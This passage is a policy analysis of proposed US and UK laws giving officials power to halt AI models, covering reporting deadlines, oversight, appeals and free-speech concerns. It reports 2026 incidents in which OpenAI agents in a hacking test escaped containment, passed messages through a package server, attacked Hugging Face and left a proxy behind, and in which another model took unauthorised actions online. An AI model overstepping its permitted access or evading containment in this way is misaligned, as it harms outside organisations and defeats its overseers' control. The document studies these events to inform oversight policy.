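A company could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day for breaching its general duties and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company with $500 million in annual revenue from its models, the bill's threshold, earns about $1.4 million a day from them, so even the smaller fine could exceed that income. A company earning $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day and could lose less by paying $20 million than by switching off its main model. EU fines for AI developers and British fines for telecoms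 companies avoid this problem because they depend on turnover.

The fines would also come late, because Homeland Security must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. During an incident, a court order would matter more. The bill lets the department ask the Attorney General to sue even before a violation has occurred, and a company that defied a court order could be held in contempt.

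Another provision weakens the duty considerably. Under the bill, a breach caused by a "technical defect" isn't a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception probably exists to protect companies from fines for minor faults, but read literally, it would also protect a company whose off switch failed during an attack, provided the company repaired the switch within a month. The exception shouldn't apply to a failure that prevents a company from carrying out an emergency order.

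### When an official could have known

If the Kill Switch Act had been in force in July 2026 and its exclusion for testing had not applied, OpenAI would have had to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. On 20 July, the company connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so on the most natural reading its report would have been due by 4 August. By then, the public had known about the incident for two weeks. The attack had ended on 13 July, and OpenAI had shut down the last version of the model it found on 29 July. An official who waited for the report would have had no known copy left to stop, but could still have set conditions for restarting the model.

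A 24-hour deadline would have made the report due on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but the official could have ordered OpenAI to list every version of the models and sent inspectors to check the list while some versions were still running.

OpenAI had noticed related problems before then, and the table shows what could have happened if the law had required reports about those too.

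| What OpenAI found | 24-hour report due | What an order could then have stopped | 15-day report due | What an order could then have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents in a hacking test were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network | 28 June | The tests, ten days before the escape of 8 July | 12 July | The end of the attack, when activity was already falling |
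| 5 July: administrator-level compromise of the package server | 6 July | The resumption of testing on 7 July | 20 July | Remaining versions of the models |
| 19 July: suspicious activity in research systems | 20 July | Remaining versions of the models | 3 August | No known copies; only a restart |
| 20 July: the link with Hugging Face | 21 July | Remaining versions of the models | 4 August | No known copies; only a restart |

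The best opportunity was on 6 July, when an official could have told OpenAI not to resume testing until it understood how the server had been compromised. For that to happen, OpenAI would have needed a duty to report what it found on 5 July, with a short deadline. A 15-day deadline from that date would have expired a week after the attack ended.

At the time, OpenAI's incident leaders didn't yet understand what the agents were doing, so the report might have described little more than a compromised server. An official who received many such reports could have overlooked it. The law could reduce that risk by requiring a short initial notice that answers a few specific questions, such as whether an agent had gained access that nobody had given it, with a full account to follow.

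Early reports would also help an official connect events at different companies. When Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an unidentified AI agent had broken in, an official who already had a notice from OpenAI could have asked whether the agent was one of OpenAI's. The two companies did not make the connection for another four days.

### Whether the developer would act first

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a government order would help much in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a bill to solve cyber intrusions. The July dates support him, at least for a law that gives companies 15 days to report. A developer has the engineers and the access, so it can usually stop its own system before an official can order it to.

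TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, goes further, arguing that no shutdown power would have prevented Anthropic's breaches or the flood of malicious packages on RubyGems. On this view, companies need to know which credentials and network paths an agent can reach, and be able to revoke them without stopping everything else.

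That is good advice, but a company can follow much of it and still fail. OpenAI let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June. It revoked credentials and blocked known routes on 5 and 6 July, but its agents got out on 8 July. A direction could help if a developer stops too little or restarts too soon, even if the developer had acted first. An official could also direct a company to revoke an agent's access, so she doesn't have to choose between the article's remedy and a direction.

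Thierer also worries that a legal requirement would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing the minimum instead of competing to be safer. This is most plausible for rules that a company can satisfy with paperwork. An unprepared company would find it harder to pass a regular exercise in which it had to find and stop every copy of a model within a set time.

Supporters of the bill predict the opposite. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that companies able to monitor and stop their agents will win customers from those that can't. Neither he nor Thierer offers evidence of how such a law affects AI companies, since none has operated under one. But companies were free to compete on safety before July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic both still missed serious incidents.

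Thierer also thinks a government switch for any communications technology is "extraordinarily dangerous" if misused, and he raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. These are strong reasons to limit what officials can demand, particularly their power to choose which users to cut off. They are weaker objections to an order that stops an internal hacking test, because such an order silences no member of the public.

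### Copies outside the developer's systems

Shutting down the developer's computers achieves little if the model is already running somewhere else. In July the models stayed on OpenAI's computers, but if one had copied its own weights to a rented server, OpenAI could have shut down every machine it owned without stopping that copy.

The best response is to let officials direct cloud companies and data centres too. The largest models need a lot of specialised hardware, so a copy of one would probably run in a commercial data centre, whose operator could disconnect it. Finding the right machines would be difficult, because the copy might have rented them with stolen credentials or spread itself across several companies' machines. Some could be in countries whose governments wouldn't help. The government could still ask the developer for technical details that would help others recognise the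 copy.

An agent can leave things behind on other people's systems without copying its weights. On 26 May OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to create a simple web proxy, a program that passes on internet traffic, on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the proxy with the July attack, but such a program can stay online after the agent that made it has stopped. A shutdown order should therefore require the developer to trace what its agents left on other people's systems and warn the owners. The Kill Switch Act requires notice only to the model's operators and users, who may not include those owners.

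### Open-weight models

The objection is much harder to answer for open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't cut off users, remove a capability from their copies or shut them down. O'Brien and his colleagues left open-weight models out of their deployment-corrections paper because the restrictions they discussed would be largely unenforceable for such models.

The Kill Switch Act may not cover a developer that only publishes weights. It applies to companies that offer a model through a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism". A court might decide that a download link is similar, but the phrase more naturally describes a service the company keeps running. When Homeland Security revised the definitions, it would have to consider how companies make weights available, so it could clarify whether the Act covers these developers, but it still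 couldn't make them recall the weights.

Officials could direct websites to remove the download and large cloud companies to stop running the model. This would reduce casual use and make it harder to run thousands of agents at once, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it on their own machines. A power of direction is therefore most useful before the model is published, when the developer has the only copies. After that, governments would probably achieve more by helping hospitals and other likely targets fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

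### Developers in other countries

Most frontier developers are American, so a British minister would have trouble enforcing an order to shut down their models. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government relied on this limit to Britain's reach when it rejected the amendment. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had some sympathy with this position and thought a switch in one country would be largely ineffective unless providers cooperated and the whole infrastructure was controlled. Thierer similarly points out that the US Congress can't regulate Chinese systems.

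Britain couldn't prevent Americans from building a dangerous model, but it can still act at home, just as it can stop a hospital from using a dangerous drug made in a foreign factory it can't close. Some AI companies and data centres are also in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American and its models may run elsewhere.

The government's own amendments to the Bill make its objection less convincing. According to UK Parliament, amendments tabled by late August would let ministers give "vendor-related directions" to specified organisations that carry on essential activities or provide essential goods or services. If an organisation's use of a supplier's product could create a risk to national security, ministers could order the organisation to stop using, disable or modify the product, even if the supplier is outside the UK.

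Under the government's proposal, which covered the most important British organisations, a minister could tell an energy company to stop using an American model, even though she couldn't shut the model down. Each direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. Parliament would first have to approve regulations specifying which organisations ministers could direct, with a faster procedure for urgent cases.

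Such a direction would help only if the danger came from a product the organisation was using. If an agent in California were attacking a British power company from outside, telling the company to stop using the agent's model would not end the attack. Britain would need help from the developer or the American government, so ministers should decide in advance whom to call and what evidence they could share.

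Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group Control AI supported the Commons amendment, wrote on X that Britain is not "truly sovereign on AI" if it can't stop a threat on its own soil, Computer Weekly reported. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, also supports a domestic power, but argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that reliance on foreign technology already lets other governments and companies shut off British infrastructure. Boost would gain from policies that favour British cloud companies, but American officials showed in June 2026 that they could take a model off the market with a single letter.

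### Hospitals, banks and other dependent services

The more organisations build a model into their work, the more harm a shutdown can do. A TechRadar contributor points out that a large organisation may use thousands of models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent could be worse than the incident itself. This is a persuasive argument against closing a whole data centre to stop one customer's agent, but a weaker one against stopping a single model, particularly one that no hospital or bank uses.

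A milder measure may keep an essential service running. If a hospital uses a model only to summarise medical records, the developer could remove the model's access to the internet and other tools but keep the summaries available. The hospital could also switch to an earlier version or another company's model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses may need a backup system that can take over immediately if a model goes offline.

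To prepare a backup, staff have to test the replacement model with their own software and decide which work can wait if it performs worse. A backup from the same developer may share the original model's fault, and one from another company may depend on the same cloud provider. Regulators already plan for bank failures while the banks are healthy, and they could ask hospitals and banks to plan for the loss of an important AI model. Such plans would also protect them from an ordinary technical failure or a foreign government's order.

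The Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security to consider disruption at the wrong stage. The department must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but not when it issues an emergency order. An emergency order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the department must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but it need not consult anyone responsible for hospitals or banks.

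A statute could require the official to consider how each order would affect essential services before issuing it, using a list of critical customers that the developer keeps up to date. If the model isn't spreading or attacking anyone, she might give a hospital a few days to switch to its backup. If an agent is using the hospital's own access to enter other systems, even an hour may be too long, and she may have to cut the connection while staff go back to working on paper.

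## Who gives the order and how the decision is checked

An official who cuts a hospital off from an AI model, or leaves it connected, takes a risk for patients who have no say in it. A statute has to specify which official makes that decision and who can overrule her. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a government department act immediately, with review afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act, the government would have to persuade a judge first. The British amendment would give the decision to a minister, while a committee of MPs wants to give it to a new independent regulator.

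The table also covers the FRONTIER Act and a second amendment by Lord Clement-Jones that would give AISI the power. The table's time limits for the Act come from PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills.

| Proposal | Who decides | How a developer could challenge the decision | How long an order lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Petition to the department within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | No limit stated |
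| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Hearing at which Commerce must show "adequate evidence" | About 45 days for a provisional order; generally up to 90 for a final one, renewable |
| AEGIS draft | Federal judge in Washington, if Commerce applies | By opposing the application in court | No limit reported |
| UK last-resort amendment | Secretary of State | High Court, but expressly only against enforcement action | No limit stated |
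| UK amendment on AISI | AISI | Ministers would write the appeal rules later | No limit stated |
| Commons committee's proposal | New regulator, within limits set by ministers | A right of challenge, with the details still open | Still open |

### Acting first or asking a judge first

Speed is the main argument for the Kill Switch Act's design. The Homeland Security Secretary could carry out the required consultations by telephone and sign an order the same day. The Secretary would act through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, whose staff know a great deal about network attacks. The bill doesn't require anyone to consult CAISI, which employs the government's specialists in testing AI models.

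Suppose that on 20 July 2026 the department had ordered OpenAI to stop its runaway models. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, OpenAI would have had until 22 July to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would have stayed in force meanwhile. The department would then have had five days to reply, and a failure to reply would have counted as a refusal. OpenAI would also have had until 18 September to petition the federal appeals court in Washington.

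But OpenAI didn't shut down the last version of the model until 29 July, so it would have had its best argument for lifting the order only after the department's review had closed. The department would also have been reviewing its own decision. A drafter should let the developer apply again whenever the facts change, preferably to someone other than the department.

CNA reports that under the AEGIS draft, only the Commerce Department could ask the federal district court in Washington to halt a model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. This is the most independent of the designs, because federal judges have life tenure and don't have to maintain good relations with AI companies. Courts can hear urgent applications within hours, but preparing the case would take longer, since Commerce would have to show that no alternative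 could prevent the catastrophe. The draft also gives outside evaluators up to 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell Commerce about an imminent risk, which is about as long as the break-in at Hugging Face lasted.

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the company wanted courts to act as quickly as they can when workers or the public face urgent danger. Thezvi replied that American workplace law already comes close to shutting things down first and arguing later, because the Labor Secretary can get a temporary court order without telling the employer. Such an order lasts at most five days. An AI statute could copy this procedure. A judge could order a halt of a few days on modest evidence after hearing only from the government, but would have to hear from the developer before extending it. That would remove most of the difference in speed between the two designs.

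A judge's independence doesn't help if Commerce never applies. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates power in one agency of a federal government comparatively friendly to the industry. If an official in another department thought a model was dangerous and Commerce disagreed, the official could do nothing more.

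### A minister or a regulator

A British minister could act as fast as an American counterpart and would answer to Parliament for the decision. The Commons text *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026) would require a report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown direction and an attempt to arrange a debate in both Houses. But a minister might delay in the hope that the AI company will build its next data centre in Britain, or overreact to bad headlines. Because of concern about this kind of political pressure, an official rather than a minister decides where a leaking tanker goes.

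The amendment's provisions on review are wider than most. The High Court could confirm, change or cancel requirements, add its own and order compensation. However, the right to apply to the court is attached to the powers to close premises or turn off systems when the minister suspects an offence, and doesn't expressly cover the original shutdown direction. A company that received such a direction could still seek judicial review, but the court would normally decide only whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether the danger was real.

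The Lords version, in the amendments listed by UK Parliament, keeps this gap and adds a mistake. It inserts a new subsection on penalties without updating the cross-references, so the provisions on written reasons and the High Court now point to the wrong places. The penalties, up to two years in prison, are for failing to install equipment, hold exercises or make the other required preparations. Neither version expressly makes it an offence to ignore the shutdown direction, though all of these problems would be easy to fix.

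*Guardrails for Growth*, a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposes a different division of labour. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, ministers would decide what risks the country should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing or suspend a service. Ministers would therefore make the political choice before anyone knew which company it would affect. This works only if their limits are specific enough for the regulator to apply in an emergency.

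*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) also proposes a British regulator for the most advanced AI development. It would be flexible and "principles-based", which usually means setting broad outcomes and letting companies work out how to meet them. That suits a fast-changing technology, but a power to stop a model needs a more definite trigger, or the developer won't know when it could be used.

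Lord Clement-Jones's second amendment would let AISI set safety standards for some frontier systems, inspect those systems, and suspend any that fell short. AISI already has the expertise, and a new regulator could take years to hire comparable staff. But AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and they might cooperate less if it could suspend their systems. AISI was also running the test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, so with these powers it would have had to judge an incident in which it was involved. These are good reasons to keep AISI separate from the regulator, as the committee recommends, provided AISI can pass its findings to the regulator within hours. The amendment would also require AISI to show that a system had failed to meet a standard, so an escape not covered by any standard might not be grounds for suspension.

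A legally independent office can do little without staff. The title of a post on the online forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, expresses this concern about the American bill. Independence from the executive is also harder to secure in the United States. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law limiting his grounds for doing so.

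### Choosing the safeguards

A drafter can add safeguards to any of these designs. Most of these safeguards operate after the order takes effect, so they cause little delay in the emergency.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Delay before the order works |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Orders given on a pretext or without examining the evidence | An hour or so for a short statement |
| Proportionality | Closing a whole service to stop one agent | Little, if officials have a list of milder measures |
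| Expiry and renewal | Orders that outlive the danger | None |
| Review of legality | Orders outside the official's powers | None, if the order stays in force |
| Appeal on the merits | Orders based on a mistake of fact | None, if the order stays in force |
| Suspension during an appeal | Losses from a mistaken order | The whole length of the appeal |
| Compensation | Careless orders, and unfair losses for bystanders | None directly, but officials may hesitate |
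| Report to the legislature | Secret or routine use | None |
| Protection of secret evidence | Publishing a flaw that attackers could use | None for the order; days or weeks for an appeal |

The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to explain its decision to Congress, but it doesn't explicitly require an explanation to the company. The company would have 48 hours to contest an order and might not know the reasons for it. The official should give the company a short statement of reasons with the order and a full one within a day or two, and should explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the British last-resort amendment doesn't mention proportionality.

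If an order has an expiry date, the official has to justify continuing it, and the developer doesn't have to prove that it should end. A statute also needs to require officials to lift an order as soon as it is no longer necessary. Otherwise, a 45-day provisional order given to OpenAI on 20 July would have lasted until 3 September, five weeks after the company shut down the last version it found. Officials can get into the habit of renewing orders, so the statute could require a judge to approve any renewal after the first.

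Whether a court reviews an order's legality or its merits matters most when an official makes a reasonable mistake. Suppose she stops a model because its logs seem to show it copying its weights to an outside server, and the developer later proves that the file was harmless test data. A court reviewing only legality might uphold the order because her reading of the logs was sensible at the time. A merits appeal would cancel it, as Chevron's appeal did. The Kill Switch Act sends challenges to an appeals court, which normally works from the agency's written record and hears no witnesses, so it is poorly suited to settling a dispute about what an AI agent did. A merits appeal needs experts and could take weeks, but the developer could ask a judge within days to suspend the order in the meantime.

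If an appeal automatically suspended an order, a developer could restart a dangerous model just by appealing. Under the Kill Switch Act, petitioning the department doesn't automatically suspend an order, but the Act doesn't specify whether going to court does. Legislation should state that an order remains in force while a court reviews it, unless the court decides otherwise.

Compensation can be decided after the emergency. The British amendment would let the High Court award it, but the Kill Switch Act doesn't provide for it. Paying developers whenever an order proved unnecessary might make officials too cautious, so a statute could follow the maritime rule and allow developers compensation only for unreasonable orders, while still compensating blameless third parties.

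Under the government's amendments to the British Bill, a minister could withhold the reasons for a vendor-related direction and forbid its recipient to reveal that it exists. The minister would have to consider the ban necessary and proportionate. In an AI incident, most of the evidence would probably come from the developer's own logs, so there would be less reason to hide it from the developer than from the public. A ban on disclosure could stop a developer from warning the hospitals that use its model. If some evidence has to remain secret, British law provides for "special advocates", security-cleared lawyers who can see it and argue for the excluded party. Finding and briefing them takes time, so it would help to have a few who understand AI ready in advance.

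Several of these safeguards work only if the developer goes to court, and it may not want to. *License to model* (2026), by the international law firm HSF Kramer, notes that Anthropic cooperated with the government over the June export order and didn't challenge it. A company that may need the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason to cooperate. Expiry dates and reports to the legislature are especially valuable because they work even if nobody sues. Britain's seven-day deadline is better than the Kill Switch Act's report to Congress, which has no deadline.

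### Coercion and free speech

The June order had few of these safeguards. Just Security pointed out at the time that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that officials can abuse such a power even by only threatening to use it. According to Cato, Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House's "Super Intelligence Task Force", said that the administration would probably impose export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". The Commerce Secretary's final letter to Anthropic had already kept that option open.

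Cato objects that nobody has defined cooperation. No statute defines a breach, says which agency would decide whether one had occurred, or sets a penalty. A company therefore has every reason to accept whatever "voluntary" terms officials propose. This is known as jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they haven't ordered, or perhaps couldn't lawfully order. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly says the administration's actions since April amount to a de facto licensing regime, although an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any intention to create one.

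Cato's second worry is free speech. People use AI models to write, research and argue, so withdrawing a model affects what they can say and learn. A future administration could call a model dangerous because it considered the answers "too woke" or misleading. In another article, written shortly after the June order, Cato argued that AI tools are themselves speech because they represent their developers' views and choices. Courts haven't settled how far that is true. The free speech argument is strong against letting an official withdraw a chatbot over the opinions in its answers, but much weaker against stopping an agent that is stealing passwords.

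Some evidence supports the fear of retaliation. The administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon work in February 2026, after a dispute over the company's limits on military uses such as fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that this violated the First Amendment and procurement law. Judge Rita Lin granted it a preliminary injunction, Axios reported, while a parallel case continued in Washington. The EFF, a digital-rights group, sees the June order as an escalation of the same campaign.

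The June order may have been a security response to the Fable 5 jailbreak, and the earlier dispute doesn't prove it was a reprisal. Because the government gave no specific reasons, outsiders can't easily tell which it was.

The injunction also shows that Cato overstates things when it claims a company can't go to court unless the government publishes its reasons. Export controls are harder to challenge, though, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies.

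Arbitrary use of the power could also deprive the government of information, because AISI and CAISI both rely on developers to collaborate on testing. A legal expert quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why a developer would collaborate if it thought the test results were inaccurate and could lead to such aggressive action.

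Supporters of legislation reply that officials already have the power and that a statute would limit it. Rep. Ted Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* also supports legislation, as a remedy for executive overreach. Cato partly agrees, since it wants Congress to define and restrict the executive's powers over AI.

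This reply is persuasive only if the new statute also prevents officials from using export controls instead. The Kill Switch Act doesn't mention export controls, so an official who disliked its conditions could send a letter under the 2018 Act. Cimino said that Anthropic's proposal wouldn't replace export controls either, so an administration could use them to avoid the judge. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for imminent catastrophic risks by making its own emergency power exclusive. A drafter could copy that rule with a lower threshold and leave export controls for cases where the transfer to foreigners is itself dangerous. The statute should also forbid restart conditions unrelated to the incident and orders based on the opinions a model expresses.

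The government could also be required to seek a judge's approval within a few days whenever an order takes a service away from the public. An order that stops an internal test wouldn't need such quick review. A similar rule applies to film censorship in the US. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly, and could delay its release only briefly in the meantime. If judges treated the withdrawal of a chatbot similarly, a law that left it to the developer to sue within 60 days might be unconstitutional.

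### A bill written by a developer

Tight limits on officials can also benefit the companies those officials regulate. The AEGIS draft would limit state courts as well as federal officials, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, quoted by thezvi, thinks passing it would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than existing law does. The limits on state courts could matter soon because, according to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist.

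Mother Jones notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A 2025 Reason article about the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued more generally that leaders of established firms who call for regulation stand to gain from weaker competition. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said the AEGIS draft's lower threshold for frontier models could cover many Silicon Valley companies and harm start-ups, according to the Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). If the draft keeps the revenue and spending tests from Anthropic's June framework, most start-ups would be exempt.

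Cimino answered that the draft turned ideas Anthropic had promoted publicly for months into legislative language, and that the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need protection against abuse. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also pointed out that the draft would let a court stop a company, including Anthropic, from using a model internally. Anthropic promised to reconsider the risk thresholds and to make clearer that states could still regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models.

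Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI offers a more sympathetic explanation than Calvin's. He considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but says reducing the emergency power might make sense if one didn't trust the executive to use it responsibly. That power is the one a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse, and Anthropic had already clashed with the administration twice in 2026. A company would ask for much the same clauses whether it wanted protection from political abuse or wanted to avoid regulation, so its motives are hard to judge from the text.

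Outside groups draft legislation for other causes too. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the campaign group worked with Alex Sobel on the British proposal. Unlike Anthropic, ControlAI wouldn't have to obey directions issued under such a law, but it also has an interest in the outcome.

The AEGIS draft's rules on evaluators are more worrying than its authorship. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to register with Commerce but wouldn't need a licence. Bullock expects them to compete for business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Thezvi adds that the evaluator might be the government's only source of information inside the company, so a lenient one could leave Commerce with nothing to show a judge. Cimino said Anthropic was working on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".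 The simplest way would be for the regulator to assign the evaluator and the developer to pay.

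## Whether to legislate before serious gaps are shown

Since 2024, British governments have mostly argued that a new power over AI developers should wait until someone has shown a serious gap, meaning a harm or risk that existing law and voluntary cooperation can't deal with. Critics reply that the first convincing proof of a gap might be a disaster. The disagreement is hardest to settle for a power to direct developers, because ministers would need it only once cooperation had failed, and nobody can prove in advance that cooperation will fail.

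### The dispute in Britain

The Conservative government set out its conditions for legislating in February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation. It expected every country to need legislation eventually, once people understood the risks better. Until then, it would consider binding rules for the most capable models only if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks and it doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures. It also wanted to be confident that a law would not unduly hold back innovation and competition.

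Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to create these rules. When a peer asked in February 2026 how well cybersecurity law dealt with AI threats, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing rules applied to AI, including those on data protection, competition, equality and online safety.

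Members of both Houses who didn't want to wait tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel's shutdown amendment had sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. The Commons debated it on 16 June 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026), and the Bill went to the Lords the next day without it. On 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended, the minister presenting the Bill in the Lords told peers, "We regulate only where we must" (Westminster Brief, 2026).

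Peers who had read about that attack proposed more amendments in September. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko wanted to put AISI's powers in statute, and Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government resisted. Lord Clement-Jones backed the shutdown power, calling it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro.

The government rejected the shutdown power on 11 September. It said that Britain couldn't simply turn AI off, that companies were responsible for developing their products safely, and that the government would keep to a "long-term, science-led approach", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). It also pointed to the cyber defences the Bill would strengthen. In making these points, it did not deny that ministers lack the power. Officials said the government was exploring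 whether "further targeted interventions" might be needed.

Three days later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator. Regulators can't test an AI system before its release or prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that protections could not wait until the feared risks became reality. The amendment is his own, so his comment is not independent support for it.

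The government then took a partial step. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much broader power, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise any that refused. On her reading, the clause could cover an American developer because a British energy company used its model. She objected that ministers had tabled it at the last stage for substantial changes, with probably one day for debate. Neither account mentions a power to stop a model.

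On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which identifies ten gaps in British safeguards and proposes a new regulator. The government normally has two months to reply to such a report, so its reply was not yet due in early December.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants other countries to agree on four guardrails:

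- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. At home, he created a cabinet committee on AI, asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. The Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier models and into cyber defence. Somebody would need legal authority to "step in" if a developer refused, but his statement included no new power for British ministers to do so.

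### The argument for waiting

Evidence-first lawmaking rests on four premises:

- Existing law and cooperation are enough until someone shows otherwise.
- A premature law does lasting damage.
- Evidence of a serious gap will arrive in time.
- Parliament can act fast if it must.

The main reason to wait is that a law passed early could be a bad one. But waiting could mean missing the chance to act unless evidence of serious gaps arrives in time and Parliament legislates quickly.

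The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". Those that act on thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared or find that it is too late to reduce the risk at all.

Two 2025 papers with contrasting titles both favor AI policy that helps produce evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al.) argues that scientific understanding should guide policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example by making developers more transparent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell) argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and notes that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more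 evidence to delay regulation. It still concludes that the first aim of AI regulation should be to find and study the risks, and lists 15 ways to do so. Both papers would therefore support making developers disclose more, but they leave open whether officials should also be able to stop a model while the evidence comes in.

### What existing law and cooperation have covered

A lawyer can read the statutes to check whether ministers already have a suitable power. Data protection, equality and competition law don't let anyone halt a model that is evading its monitors inside a laboratory, and the Civil Contingencies Act might apply only once serious damage is close. Whether voluntary cooperation can make up for these limits depends on how companies behave. The table lists the ten gaps, as SCL summarises them, alongside the events of 2026.

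| Gap named by the committee | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definitions of unacceptable harm or risk thresholds | Developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds |
| No statutory power to access models | AISI tests models only by agreement |
| No independent verification of safety claims | METR and Redwood Research studied part of the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's cooperation, but did not check the company's own report |
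| Weak controls on training, testing, internal use and containment | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations during tests |
| No compulsory, independently scrutinised assessment before high-risk deployment | Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had missed severe misalignment |
| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | OpenAI had warning signs for weeks before the attack, and no British law required it to report them |
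| No power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment | Untested: both companies stopped their own work |
| Weak safeguards for models whose release can't be reversed | None of the incidents the two companies disclosed involved an open-weight model |
| Inadequate liability and redress | No known ruling on who should pay for the summer's attacks |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Former employees described contracts and financial disincentives that discourage staff from speaking up |

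Someone who insists on evidence of a gap before legislating could use this table to argue for introducing reporting duties and inspection rights now and leaving the halting power for later. The October amendment comes close to that position. There is no public case from 2026 of a developer refusing a British request to stop a model, but there is also none of a minister making such a request.

A company can fail to stop a model without refusing to, as OpenAI did when it resumed testing on 7 July. A test that counts only open defiance as a failure to cooperate would miss such cases. The 2024 conditions were better because they covered whether voluntary measures would work for all the relevant companies, and one careless company is enough to cause an incident.

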